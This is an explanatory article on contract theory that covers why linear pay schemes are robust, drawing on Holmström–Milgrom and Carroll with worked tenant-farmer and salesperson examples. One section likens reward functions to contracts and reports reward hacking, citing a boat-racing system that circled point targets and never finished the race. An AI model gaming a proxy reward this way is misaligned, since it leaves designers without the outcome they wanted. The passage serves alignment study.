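# Linear reward schemes and agents whose possible actions are unknown

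## The problem of rewarding results when actions cannot be seen or listed

A linear reward scheme pays in proportion to results. A salesperson on commission receives a fixed percentage of sales, and a tenant farmer on a crop-share lease keeps a fixed fraction of the harvest. The main theoretical reasons for paying this way come from two results in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can use payments to influence what another does. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1987) derived linear pay for a worker who can adjust effort over time, and Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, derived it for an employer who cannot list everything the worker is able to do. Designers of AI systems are in much the same position as Carroll's employer, because a system trained to earn reward may find ways of earning it that nobody anticipated.

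### Who moves, and what each side sees

The principal designs the reward scheme and wants the result, and the agent acts in response. For example, the principal might be a landowner and the agent a tenant farmer. The landowner first offers a rule for paying the tenant. The tenant, who knows what can be done with the field, then chooses how to farm it. After the harvest, the landowner pays the tenant according to the rule and keeps the rest. Pay can depend only on the crop, because the landowner does not see the farming and cannot infer it from the crop, which also depends on weather and luck. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The tenant makes all the effort, while the landowner takes some or all of what it yields.

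*Output*, written y, is the value to the principal of what the agent's action produces, which here is the value of the crop. An *action* is a pair (F, c), where F is a probability distribution over output and c is the cost to the agent. For example, spending 1 on labour for an even chance of a crop worth 1 or 7 is an action. The definition ignores the physical nature of the work, so ploughing and weeding count as the same action if they cost the tenant the same and give the same probability distribution over crop values.

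A *contract* is a rule w(y) that sets the agent's payment for each output, for instance "2 if the crop is worth at least 5, otherwise nothing". A *linear* contract has the form w(y) = αy, where α is the agent's *share*. If α = 1/2, the tenant receives 3.5 for a crop worth 7. An *affine* contract adds a fixed wage to a linear one.

The simplest version of the model assumes that both parties are *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about the expected amount, not its spread. To a risk-neutral tenant, a sure 3 and a coin toss between 0 and 6 are equally good. A party's *expected payoff* is the probability-weighted average of its payoff, which is w(y) − c for the agent and y − w(y) for the principal. If the crop is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, a half share gives each side 2 on average, before the tenant's costs.

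*Limited liability* means that the agent's payment cannot fall below a floor, usually zero. A tenant whose harvest fails may receive nothing, but owes nothing. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) point out in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that the problem is easy to solve without such a limit. The principal sells the agent the whole project for just under the most it can be expected to earn after costs. The agent then keeps every extra dollar, and so picks the best action. But agents do not usually buy the project they work on, and some, such as a tenant without savings, cannot.

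The *known actions* are those the principal is sure the agent can take. In the textbook model, these are the agent's only actions. Carroll allows the agent to have others that the principal doesn't know about. For example, a landowner may know that a tenant can farm carefully, but not what else the tenant could do with the field. The principal's *guarantee* from a contract is her lowest expected payoff across all action sets that contain the known actions.

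### What the cheapest scheme looks like

Suppose first that the principal knows everything, and that the agent has just two actions: working, at cost c, and shirking, at no cost. Output y has probability p(y) if the agent works and q(y) if the agent shirks. Consider a contract that makes a payment t at one output y and nothing elsewhere. Switching from shirking to working raises the agent's expected pay by t × (p(y) − q(y)), and this has to cover the cost of working. The smallest payment that does so is

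t = c / (p(y) − q(y)),

and the principal, who pays it with probability p(y), expects to spend

p(y) × t = c / (1 − q(y)/p(y)).

This bill is lowest at the output where p(y)/q(y) is highest. This fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the output is under the wanted action than under the alternative. A dollar of expected pay at output y adds 1 − q(y)/p(y) dollars to the agent's incentive to work, so moving that dollar to the output with the highest ratio never weakens the incentive. The cheapest contract therefore pays only at the output that best distinguishes working from shirking.

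*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a numerical example with three outputs that fits the landowner and the tenant. The example adds a third action, doing nothing, which does not change the rule here.

| Tenant's action | Chance of crop worth 0 | Chance of crop worth 1 | Chance of crop worth 7 | Cost to tenant | Expected crop |
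|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the field idle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farm casually | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Farm carefully | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 |

The landowner wants careful farming, but the tenant can save 1 by farming casually. A crop worth 7 is 5/3 times as likely under careful farming as under casual farming. For a crop worth 1 the ratio is only 1/3, so paying for that crop would encourage casual farming. The cheapest contract therefore pays only for the crop worth 7, and the payment is 1 / (5/6 − 1/2) = 3. The tenant then expects 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 1/2 from farming carefully and 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 1/2 from farming casually. By the usual convention, the tenant breaks this tie in the landowner's favour, and a slightly higher payment would make the tenant prefer careful farming without the convention. The landowner expects 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

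No linear contract does as well. The tenant farms carefully only if 6α − 2 is at least 4α − 1, which requires a share of one half and leaves the landowner with 3. A share of one quarter is just enough to get the tenant to farm casually, and it also leaves the landowner with 3. The linear contract falls short by half a unit because a half share pays the tenant 0.5 for a crop worth 1, which casual farming produces three times as often as careful farming does. To offset this encouragement to farm casually, the payment for the good crop has to rise from 3 to 3.5.

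The best contract here pays more for the better crop, but optimal contracts do not always pay more for higher output. The 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues gives an example with six possible outputs and four actions in which the optimal contract pays about 3.93 for an output of 5, about 2.04 for 5.1, and nothing for 5.2. Only the most costly action can produce 5.2, and it adds less to output than to cost, so the principal does not want to encourage it. A salesperson on such a contract could earn more by hiding or cancelling an order.

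The same logic governs pay when the agent dislikes risk, though the payments are then less concentrated. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the condition for two levels of effort, high and low:

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ × [1 − f_L(y)/f_H(y)].

Here u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, f_H and f_L are the probability densities of output under high and low effort, and λ and μ are constants large enough to make the agent accept the job and work hard. Output enters the right-hand side only through the likelihood ratio, so the agent earns more when the result would be stronger evidence of high effort. Pay follows this pattern of statistical inference even though the principal already knows that the agent works hard under the contract, because it is the cheapest way to make slacking unattractive. Holmström also explains that higher output can earn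 lower pay in this version, since a very good result may be a sign that conditions were good and the agent made little effort.

Linear pay is optimal in one simple case, where the project can only fail, with output 0, or succeed, with one fixed output. Any payment for success is then a share of output. With three or more possible outputs, a payment scheme need not be linear.

### Why plain shares are a puzzle

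In their 1980s survey *The theory of contracts*, Hart and Holmstrom identified this sensitivity as the main problem with the basic model. Even slight changes in what output reveals about the agent's action change the best scheme, while what output is worth hardly affects it. To show how loosely pay is tied to the value of output, they start from any two-action case in which the optimal payment rises with output, then relabel output so that it becomes a linear function of that payment. The optimal scheme in the new case is linear, but only because the labels were chosen to make it so. Relabeling can produce almost any other shape too, so the model allows for linear pay but gives no reason to expect it.

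Yet linear pay is common, even across trades with very different uncertainties. Hart and Holmstrom remark that sharecropping rules are almost exclusively linear, although the risks farmers face vary greatly. Sharecropping is still in use, and according to farmdoc daily (2026), crop-share leases covered 26 percent of the acres on the average Illinois farm in 2024, down from 30 percent in 2020 as cash rents gained ground. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, observe that revenue-sharing contracts often follow simple linear rules, and that in many settings the parties tailor them to individual agents or markets, and revise them over time, less than the theory suggests they should. Holmström likewise argues that the many different jobs paid by piece rates, a set amount per item, cannot all happen to have similar likelihood ratios.

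One possible explanation for simple contracts is that intricate ones cost money to write, but Hart and Holmstrom doubt that this is the only reason. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine show that many of these regularities can be explained by a model in which both parties, such as a franchisor and a franchisee, contribute effort that the other cannot see. Hart and Holmstrom put most weight on robustness. A scheme has to perform across a wider range of circumstances than the model specifies, and an intricate scheme will tend to do worse the more options the agent has. In their simplest example, contracts that pay less for higher output stop working once the agent can throw output away, whatever the likelihood ratios are. They also apply the point to a scheme due to the economist James Mirrlees, which looks nearly perfect in theory and combines flat pay with a severe penalty for very low output.

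An extra option can change which contract is better for the landowner. Suppose the tenant can also do something the landowner never considered, which is to scatter untested seed at no cost, with a 1/5 chance of a crop worth 7 and otherwise nothing. Under the contract that pays 3 for the good crop, this gamble is worth 0.6 to the tenant and careful farming is worth 0.5, so the tenant gambles and the landowner's expected payoff drops from 3.5 to 0.8. Under a half share, the gamble is worth 0.7 to the tenant and careful farming is worth 1, so the tenant keeps farming carefully and the landowner still expects 3.

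That comparison depends on the gamble, however. If the chance of success rises to 2/5, the tenant gambles under both contracts, and the landowner expects 1.6 from the contract that pays only for the good crop but only 1.4 from the half share. A case for linear pay therefore has to compare contracts over all the actions the agent might have, rather than a single action chosen to favor linear pay.

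### Reward functions as contracts

An AI designer who uses reinforcement learning writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and training pushes the system to maximise that score. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) treat this rule as a contract. The designer is the principal, the *learned agent* (the system whose behaviour comes from the training) is the agent, and the score takes the place of pay, although the designer gives up no money. Contracts are incomplete partly because nobody can foresee and describe every contingency, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions routinely and predictably fall short for the same reason. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system circled around targets that earned points and never finished the race. Points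 were a *proxy measure*, an observable quantity rewarded in place of the value the designer cares about, whereas the principal in the basic contract model can reward the valued output itself. Scoring highly without delivering what the designer wanted is called *reward hacking*. More recent work formalises the analogy. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats a language model as the agent in a principal-agent problem, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies economists' results on agents who shift effort toward whatever the principal can measure.

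The boat's designers had not listed circling the targets as a possible action, and the landowner had not listed scattering untested seed. A designer who expects such gaps cannot choose a reward by working out likelihood ratios for every possible action, because the list of actions is incomplete. The problem is to find which shape of reward still works when the agent has actions the designer did not foresee.

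## Linear pay because the agent can choose when to work

The older of the two arguments for linear pay assumes that the agent can watch results come in and adjust effort along the way, which the textbook model does not allow. Schemes that look excellent when the agent makes a single choice at the start can then fail badly. This argument applies even if the principal knows everything the agent can do.

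### A near-perfect scheme and how it fails

Mirrlees's scheme of flat pay with a severe penalty, which Hart and Holmstrom used as a warning, comes from an ordinary example. Output is y = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is normally distributed random noise. The agent dislikes risk, so the principal would like to offer a steady wage, but that would give the agent no reason to work.

The principal can get around this problem because the noise follows a bell curve. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and working raises average output from 0 to 1. An output of −3 is then 33 times as likely from an agent who shirks as from one who works, and an output of −5 is 245 times as likely. The ratio grows without limit as output falls, so a low enough output is close to proof of shirking. The principal can therefore pay a flat wage and impose a harsh penalty if output falls below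 some very low cutoff. The table shows four such schemes for an agent who loses 1 unit of utility by working. In each, the penalty is just large enough to make work worthwhile.

| Cutoff | Chance of penalty if the agent works | Chance of penalty if the agent shirks | Penalty needed (in utility) | Expected loss to an agent who works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.167 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
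| −3 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.024 |
| −4 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 31,900 | 0.009 |

Each lower cutoff needs a harsher penalty, but the penalty becomes so much rarer that a hard-working agent loses less on average. The wage has to make up only the amount in the last column, which shrinks toward zero. As Holmström explains, the principal can therefore get as close as she likes to the payoff she would have if she could see effort, though she never reaches it. This works only if the agent's utility has no lower limit, so that a harsher penalty is always available. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but he and Milgrom took it as a sign that the model lacked something, rather than simply assuming linear pay.

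The agent in the model never looks at the results before the end. Suppose instead that an agent facing the cutoff of −3 can see the output so far at the halfway point and decide whether to go on working. An agent who has worked until then, with average luck, has produced 0.5. Stopping now raises the chance of a penalty from about 8 in a billion to about 4 in 10 million. With a penalty of 759, that added risk costs the agent about 0.0003 on average, while stopping saves 0.5, half the cost of working, so the agent stops. Carrying on is worthwhile only if output at halfway is below about −0.74, which happens to a hard-working agent about one time in 25.

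Bonuses for reaching a target have a milder form of the same weakness. Holmström describes a salesperson who earns a bonus if her sales for the month exceed a target. If she has already met the target, or is far short with the month nearly over, another sale now earns her nothing, so she may hold it back to get a head start on next month's bonus. Holmström regards this sort of gaming as common and cites field studies of bonuses and sales timing. A commission removes the motive because each sale adds the same amount to her pay.

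### The same incentive in every period

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) presents a model in which linear pay is optimal. In each period, one of a fixed list of outcomes occurs, such as a sale or no sale. Before each period, the agent sees everything that has happened so far and chooses effort by choosing the probabilities of the outcomes. The cost of effort depends on those probabilities. The principal pays once, at the end, and can base the payment on the complete record, including the order of events.

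Two assumptions make the periods alike. The technology is stationary, meaning that the agent can choose from the same probabilities at the same costs in every period. The agent also has exponential utility,

u = −exp(−r × (pay − cost of effort)),

where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. The cost of effort is an amount of money, such as income the agent gives up elsewhere. Suppose the agent has earned W so far, after effort costs, and expects to earn a further random amount X. Then

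E[−exp(−r(W + X))] = exp(−rW) × E[−exp(−rX)].

Past earnings only multiply the agent's expected utility by a positive number, so they cannot change which choice is best or how willing the agent is to take the next gamble.

Both parts of this assumption matter. Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, identify two ways in which past success could otherwise affect the agent's next choice. A richer agent might become more willing to take risks, which exponential utility rules out. A richer agent might also care less about an extra dollar while finding effort as unpleasant as before. Because the cost of effort is in dollars, the unpleasantness of effort falls along with the value of an extra dollar.

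The rest of the argument works backward from the last period. Whatever has happened by then, the principal faces the same problem as in a one-period relationship, so the same contract is best. She gains nothing by using the last period to reward or punish earlier results, by asking for more effort after some histories than after others. The agent values any such arrangement at a definite sum of money, and she does at least as well by paying or withholding that sum directly. The one-period contract is therefore also best in the next-to-last period, and so on back to the first.

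Total pay is then the sum of the one-period payments, so it depends only on how many times each outcome occurred. If a day with a sale pays 100 and a day without one pays 40, then 20 days of work pay 800 plus 60 for each sale. Economists call this linear, though strictly it is affine. The principal has a record of the order of sales but ignores it. According to Holmström, this is because she wants the same effort every day, and the timing of sales is irrelevant for that purpose.

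He also contrasts this agent with the one in Mirrlees's example, who can vary only average output. The principal in that example can set a separate payment for every possible output, so she can fine-tune her scheme to exploit small differences in likelihood. In the 1987 model, the agent controls the probability of every outcome. Edmans and Gabaix observe that this extra freedom simplifies the principal's problem, because fewer contracts will get the agent to choose the probabilities she wants.

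### How large the share should be

To find the size of the share, Holmstrom and Milgrom let the periods become very short. Cumulative output then follows a *Brownian motion*, the jagged path that results from adding up many tiny independent shocks. The agent controls its *drift*, the average rate at which output accumulates, but not the size of the fluctuations. In the best scheme, pay is linear in final output and the agent works at a constant rate.

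The agent controls every probability in the first version but only an average in the second. Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, explain why. In a period of length Δ, they make each possible profit proportional to √Δ, and they set effort costs so that the agent moves the probabilities away from a fixed benchmark only by amounts of order √Δ. Expected profit in a period is then of order Δ, which adds up to a finite total over the year. As Δ shrinks to zero, the variance depends only on the benchmark, so the agent cannot affect it.

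Final output is therefore normal with mean e and variance σ², as in Mirrlees's example, but linear pay is now best because the agent had more options along the way. Mirrlees's agent can only change the mean of a normal distribution, but an agent who watches the path of output can steer it to produce essentially any distribution of final output, an observation Holmström credits to Michael Harrison.

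Since the best contract has the form αy + β, only the share α and the fixed payment β remain to be found. When pay is normal and utility is exponential, a risky payment is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance. In money terms, the agent's payoff is

αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ².

The agent raises effort until its marginal cost equals the share, so c′(e) = α. The principal expects (1 − α)e − β. The fixed payment only moves money from one party to the other, so the best share is the one that maximises their joint payoff,

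e − c(e) − ½rα²σ².

Raising α slightly increases effort at the rate 1/c″, where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 − c′(e), or 1 − α, to the joint payoff. The higher share also makes the agent bear more risk, which costs rασ². At the best share the gain equals the loss:

(1 − α)/c″ = rασ², and so α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″).

For example, suppose amounts are in thousands of dollars a year and c(e) = e²/200, so that c″ = 0.01. If r = 0.02 and σ = 50, then rσ²c″ = 0.5, and the best share is two thirds. The agent produces 66.7 on average, at an effort cost of 22.2 and a risk cost of 11.1, which leaves a joint payoff of 33.3. A full share would raise average output to 100 but reduce the joint payoff to 25, because the agent would work harder and bear all the risk. If the standard deviation doubled to 100, the best share would fall to one third.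 A risk-neutral agent, with r = 0, would receive a full share, which amounts to buying the project.

If the agent in this example could earn nothing elsewhere, the fixed payment β would be −11.1, and the agent would owe the principal money at the end of any year in which output fell below 16.7, which happens about one year in six. Limited liability would rule out this contract. The principal also has to know r, σ and the cost of effort to choose the share, so the model describes a principal who is well informed except that she cannot see effort. The model became a standard tool because such calculations are easy, and Holmström and Milgrom later extended it to agents with several tasks and imperfect measures of performance.

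### What makes the pay linear

In the story of the salesperson, linear pay is best because she would game any other scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom present their result similarly, arguing that the best rule in a rich environment has to work well in many circumstances and so cannot be a complicated function of results. They attribute linearity partly to the agent's ability to undermine and exploit complicated rules. Walton and Carroll (2022) still place Holmstrom and Milgrom's model among arguments that a wide range of possible actions lets the agent game any nonlinear scheme.

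Most of the proofs, however, do not use manipulation. Hellwig and Schmidt point out that it plays no role in the version with separate periods or in the continuous version where the principal sees the whole path of every outcome count, yet pay is linear in both. Carroll credits stationarity instead, and Hemmer (2017), in *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives*, also calls it the key to the result. Carroll also quotes Holmstrom and Milgrom's remark that linear rules are probably popular because they are robust, and that their model does not make this point as effectively as they would like.

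Suppose customers are easier to persuade in December, so the principal wants more effort then. In the continuous model, the commission at any moment equals the marginal cost of the effort she wants at that moment, so the December commission would generally differ from the November one. The agent still watches results and adjusts effort as before, but total pay is no longer a linear function of total sales. A real salesperson might respond by booking November's orders in December, but the agent in the model can vary effort and cannot move a sale from one month to another.

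A second gap between the theorem and the story is that the theorem makes pay linear in the *counts* of outcomes, which need not make it linear in profits. Suppose a period can bring a profit of 0, 1 or 2, and the one-period contract pays 0, 3 or 4 respectively. Two periods with a profit of 1 each pay 6, while a period with 0 followed by a period with 2 pays only 4, although total profit is the same. This can happen because payments reflect the agent's cost of making each outcome more likely, which may have little to do with what the outcome is worth. The gap disappears when there are only two outcomes, such as a sale or no sale, because the number of successes then determines total profit.

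Holmstrom and Milgrom do obtain pay that is linear in profits, in a continuous version where the principal sees only total profit and not its sources. The agent can then reach any level of expected profit at the lowest cost, by spreading effort until one more dollar of profit costs the same from every source. The principal therefore has to pay the same share of profit from every source. The agent's ability to rearrange effort unseen does matter in this version.

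Hellwig and Schmidt show that this result has no direct counterpart when time is divided into separate periods, however short. A principal who sees the running total can subtract the previous period's total from the current one and learn which outcome occurred. Even the final total may be enough to recover this kind of detail. If the possible profits are −1, 1 and 1/e (0.3679...), the principal can work out from the decimals of the total how often the third outcome occurred. A principal with this information would go back to paying by counts.

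Hellwig and Schmidt add two restrictions to recover linearity in profits. The principal sees only the total output at the end, and the agent can secretly destroy some output before she counts it. As in Hart and Holmstrom's example, pay then cannot fall as output rises. The principal gains nothing by asking the agent to report what happened along the way, since any scheme that uses such reports does no better for her than some scheme based on the total alone.

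This rules out the contract that pays 0, 3 and 4. Over three periods, profits of 1, 1 and 1 would earn the agent 9, while profits of 2, 2 and 0 would earn only 8 despite the higher total. Given enough periods, every nonlinear scheme that repeats the same payments each period will pay more for some sequence of profits than for another with a higher total. The principal could still choose a nonlinear function of the total that does not treat every period alike. But Hellwig and Schmidt prove that if the periods are short enough, a linear scheme gives her a payoff as close as she likes to the best possible one. The share follows the same formula as before, except that c(e) is now the agent's lowest cost of producing a given expected total.

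Because the agent can game the scheme by hiding and destroying output, the principal is limited to rules under which pay depends only on total output and never falls as that total rises. The best of these rules gives constant incentives because the environment is stationary, meaning that the agent's preferences and technology stay the same from period to period. The salesperson's story gives a sound reason for linear pay when both conditions hold, though with separate periods the linear scheme is only approximately the best one.

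### When the assumptions change

Frequent adjustment alone does not make linear contracts optimal. Hellwig and Schmidt describe work by Holger Müller in which an agent chooses the mean of a normally distributed output in each period. Even with many periods, linear contracts are not optimal in this model, and rare, severe penalties again come arbitrarily close to the ideal. An agent who adjusts effort a thousand times a year still makes each choice before the normal noise is drawn, so a very low output is nearly conclusive evidence of low effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's version with separate periods avoids this problem because it has a finite number of possible outcomes.

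Whether the best schemes approach linear ones also depends on the size of individual outcomes. In the usual limit, each outcome shrinks as the periods get shorter, so output moves in many small steps. Hellwig and Schmidt also report an analysis by Hellwig in which outcomes keep their size but become rarer, as for a salesperson who lands a few large contracts a year. Output then moves in jumps, and the best schemes do not approach linear ones however short the periods become.

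Some agents can also choose how much risk to take. Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2015), in *Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management*, study a manager who chooses the amounts v₁ and v₂ to hold of two risky assets. The principal observes the portfolio's value continuously. She can add up the squares of its small changes (its *quadratic variation*) to work out v₁² + v₂², but not v₁ and v₂ separately.

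Among the contracts that Cvitanić and his co-authors consider, the best one for a manager with exponential utility is linear in the portfolio's value and its quadratic variation. In their numerical example, the principal uses the second term to reward fluctuation when the manager starts with too little of one asset, and to penalise it when the manager starts with too much. Leaving this term out can substantially reduce her payoff. If she can also observe the price of one of the assets and make pay depend on it, she can do as well as if she chose the holdings herself. In an earlier model by Sung, the agent also chooses risk, but the principal sees only final output, and pay that is linear in final output is still best.

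Exponential utility removes the effects of wealth, but they return in a long relationship. In Sannikov's (2008) model, the agent is paid along the way and responds to becoming richer or poorer. Over short intervals, such as a month, the best contract resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's, so linear pay describes it well. Over a career it may not, because the principal lowers the cost of incentives by paying earlier or later than the agent would like.

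Hemmer changes the agent's preferences and keeps the rest of the 1987 model largely intact. His agent has square-root utility of money and experiences effort as unpleasant rather than as a loss of income. The best contract is then linear in the agent's utility, so that pay in cash is the square of a linear function of measured performance X:

(φ + bX)² = φ² + 2φbX + b²X².

With φ = 10 and b = 0.02, the agent earns 100 at X = 0, 144 at X = 100 and 196 at X = 200. The first 100 units of performance add 44 to the agent's pay and the next 100 add 52, so the departure from linear pay is modest here, though it grows with b. With these preferences, the principal would normally gain by making later work depend on earlier results. The result depends on ruling this out, which Hemmer does by assuming that the principal commits at the start to equipment suited to one particular level of effort.

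Linear pay can also arise without exponential utility, normal noise or continuous time, if the agent sees each shock before choosing how hard to work. Suppose output is a + η, where a is effort and η is a shock that the agent has already observed. If effort costs g(a) in money, the agent picks a to maximise w(a + η) − g(a), whatever the agent's attitude to risk. To get the same effort a* after every shock, the contract has to satisfy

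w′(a* + η) = g′(a*) for every η.

The right-hand side does not depend on the shock, so the slope of the contract has to be the same at every output. Edmans and Gabaix extend this reasoning to many periods and show that neither the distribution of the shocks nor the agent's utility function affects the slope. If the agent instead chooses effort before the shock, incentives have to be right only on average, and contracts of many shapes can achieve that. If effort lowers the value of the agent's pay by a proportion rather than by a sum of money, the percentage change in pay is linear in output. Edmans and Gabaix consider this version a better fit for chief executives.

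The derivation takes the target a* as given. A principal might want more effort after some shocks than after others, and the contract's slope would then generally not be constant. Edmans and Gabaix answer that when output is very large relative to the agent's pay, as for the head of a big firm, the principal wants the highest productive effort after every shock. Hemmer objects that their order of events is a serious restriction, since few managers know before they act how all the uncertainty in a period will turn out. η also cannot represent errors in measuring output, because the agent would have to know those errors in advance.

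In *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, Carroll and Meng (2016) ask whether giving the agent the same incentive at every output is enough to make linear pay the best choice for a principal who cares only about profit. In their model, both parties are risk-neutral, limited liability applies, and the agent again sees the shock before choosing effort. They find that it can be enough, but only if the principal knows a lower bound on the shocks and does not know an upper bound.

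## Linear pay because the agent may have unknown actions

The principal in Carroll's model knows far less than the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's. She knows some of the agent's possible actions, but not what else the agent can do or how likely any possibility is. She therefore judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the least she can expect to earn from it whatever other actions the agent has. Dütting and colleagues call this the robust, or max-min, approach. Carroll proves that a linear contract achieves the highest guarantee.

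### What a share of output guarantees

The rest of the model is the basic one, with risk-neutral parties, limited liability at zero and ties broken in the principal's favour. The lowest possible output is 0. The known actions can be anything, provided at least one produces more on average than it costs.

Suppose the principal offers a share α, and let U₀ be the most the agent can expect to earn, after costs, from the known actions. Whatever other actions the agent has,

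E[w(y)] ≥ E[w(y)] − c ≥ U₀,

because costs are never negative and extra actions cannot hurt an agent who is free to ignore them. At every output, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α dollars for each dollar she pays:

y − w(y) = ((1 − α)/α) × w(y).

Her expected payoff is therefore at least

((1 − α)/α) × U₀.

In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Carroll gives the example of an agent with a known action that produces 90 on average at a cost of 10. With a one-third share of output, the agent can expect 30 − 10 = 20 from this action and will accept nothing worse. The agent's expected pay is therefore at least 20, and since the principal keeps two dollars for every dollar she pays, she can expect at least 40. This holds for any distribution of output and whatever the agent's reason for preferring another action.

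Now suppose output can be 0, 50 or 100. The principal knows of two actions the agent can take, doing nothing at no cost and working at a cost of 12. Work produces 0 with probability 0.1, 50 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.6, which is 75 on average. Under a 40% share, the agent expects 30 − 12 = 18 from working, and the principal keeps 1.5 dollars for each dollar she pays the agent. Her guarantee is 1.5 × 18 = 27. If the agent has only the two known actions, the agent works and the principal expects 60% of 75, or 45.

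The principal cannot count on more than 27 from this contract. Suppose the agent also has a costless gamble that produces 100 with probability 0.45 and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays the agent 18 on average, the same as working. If its chance of success is very slightly higher, the agent prefers it, and the principal's payoff drops from 45 to just over 27.

### The best share

Under a share α, the worst unknown action is one that costs the agent nothing and pays just enough to compete with working. It has to pay αE[y] − c on average, where E[y] and c are the mean output and cost of the known action. Dividing by α gives its average output, E[y] − c/α. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of that, so her guarantee is

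(1 − α)(E[y] − c/α) = E[y] + c − (αE[y] + c/α).

The last bracket contains the two costs of choosing a share. A large share gives away more of the output, and a small one lets a worse action tempt the agent. The bracket is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at

α* = √(c/E[y]),

and the guarantee is then

E[y] + c − 2√(cE[y]) = (√E[y] − √c)².

With a mean of 75 and a cost of 12, the best share is √0.16 = 0.4 and the guarantee is 75 + 12 − 60 = 27. In Carroll's example, with a mean of 90 and a cost of 10, the one-third share is also the best.

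If the principal knows several productive actions, she picks the one with the largest value of √E[y] − √c and sets the share based on that action. It may not be the action that creates the most surplus. Suppose the agent can also work extra hard, producing 90 on average at a cost of 24. This raises the surplus from 63 to 66, but a contract based on extra hard work guarantees the principal only about 21. She does better with the 40% share, because she would have to give the agent a larger share to make the costlier action attractive.

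Which of the landowner's two contracts was better depended on the tenant's gamble, but the same calculation lets us rank them by their guarantees. The contract that pays 3 for the good crop guarantees the landowner only 0.67, while the half share guarantees 1. The best share is about 58%, which guarantees 1.07.

### Shares compared with bonuses

Many contracts that are not linear also have positive guarantees. In the example with outputs of 0, 50 and 100, suppose the principal pays a bonus b for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. The agent expects 0.6b − 12 from working. The worst unknown action is a costless gamble between 0 and 100 that pays the same amount, so it succeeds with probability 0.6 − 12/b. The principal's guarantee is

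(0.6 − 12/b)(100 − b) = 72 − 0.6b − 1200/b.

This is highest at b = √2000, or about 44.7, where it equals about 18.3.

| Contract | Principal's expected payoff if the agent has only the known actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 20 for an output of 100 | 63 | 0 |
| 16% share | 63 | 0 |
| Bonus of 44.7 for an output of 100 | 48.2 | 18.3 |
| 40% share | 45 | 27 |

A bonus of 20 is worth 12 on average to an agent who works, which just covers the cost of working. The principal therefore keeps the whole surplus of 63 if her list of the agent's possible actions is complete. But because the agent gains nothing by working, he would prefer any costless action with even a 1% chance of producing 100. If he has an action with that 1% chance, the principal expects 0.8 instead of 63, and her payoff approaches 0 as the chance shrinks.

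A 16% share has the same weakness. It also pays 12 on average for work, so a costless action with a tiny chance of success again draws the agent away. A contract's slope therefore matters as well as its shape. A linear contract protects the principal only if the agent would lose something by abandoning the known action.

Economists often build models in which the principal knows every action, and restrict her to linear contracts because they are easier to analyse. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this practice. If the principal's list of actions is complete, the best share in the example is 16%, not 40%. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, draws a similar contrast with a Russian school of control theory. Its members concluded that proportional pay does no better than schemes that compensate the agent's costs or pay for reaching a set level. If costs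 rise with the square of output, for example, paying a constant rate per unit costs the principal twice as much as reimbursing the agent. Novikov explains that the two conclusions are compatible because in the Russian models the principal knows the agent's costs.

### Why no other contract does better

To prove that a linear contract is best, Carroll starts with an arbitrary contract and constructs a linear one whose guarantee is at least as high. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter version of the proof.

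Let w be any contract with a positive guarantee V(w), and let U₀(w) be the most the agent can expect under w from the known actions. Each possible output y gives a point on a graph, with the agent's pay w(y) on the horizontal axis and what the principal keeps, y − w(y), on the vertical axis. An action produces each output with some probability, so its expected payoffs are a weighted average of these points. The possible averages fill the smallest convex region that contains all the points.

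The agent will not choose an action with expected pay below U₀(w). The worst case for the principal is therefore the lowest point of the region at or to the right of U₀(w). Because the region is convex, a straight line passes through this worst point with the whole region on or above it. In symbols, there are numbers μ and λ such that

y − w(y) ≥ μ + λw(y) for every output y, and V(w) = μ + λU₀(w).

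The line slopes upward, so λ is positive. If output is 0, the principal keeps nothing at best, so she can have a positive guarantee only if higher expected pay for the agent forces up her own payoff. Kambhampati and colleagues find μ and λ differently, by imagining an opponent who designs the unknown action to minimise the principal's payoff while keeping the agent willing to take it. The opponent's problem is a linear programme, and μ and λ solve its dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value.

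Next, raise the agent's pay at each output until the inequality becomes an equality. The result is

w′(y) = (y − μ)/(1 + λ).

This contract, w′, pays at least as much as w at every output, so the agent can expect at least as much from the known actions. The principal's payoff equals μ plus λ times the agent's pay, so she is guaranteed at least μ + λU₀(w′). This is no less than μ + λU₀(w), the guarantee from the original contract.

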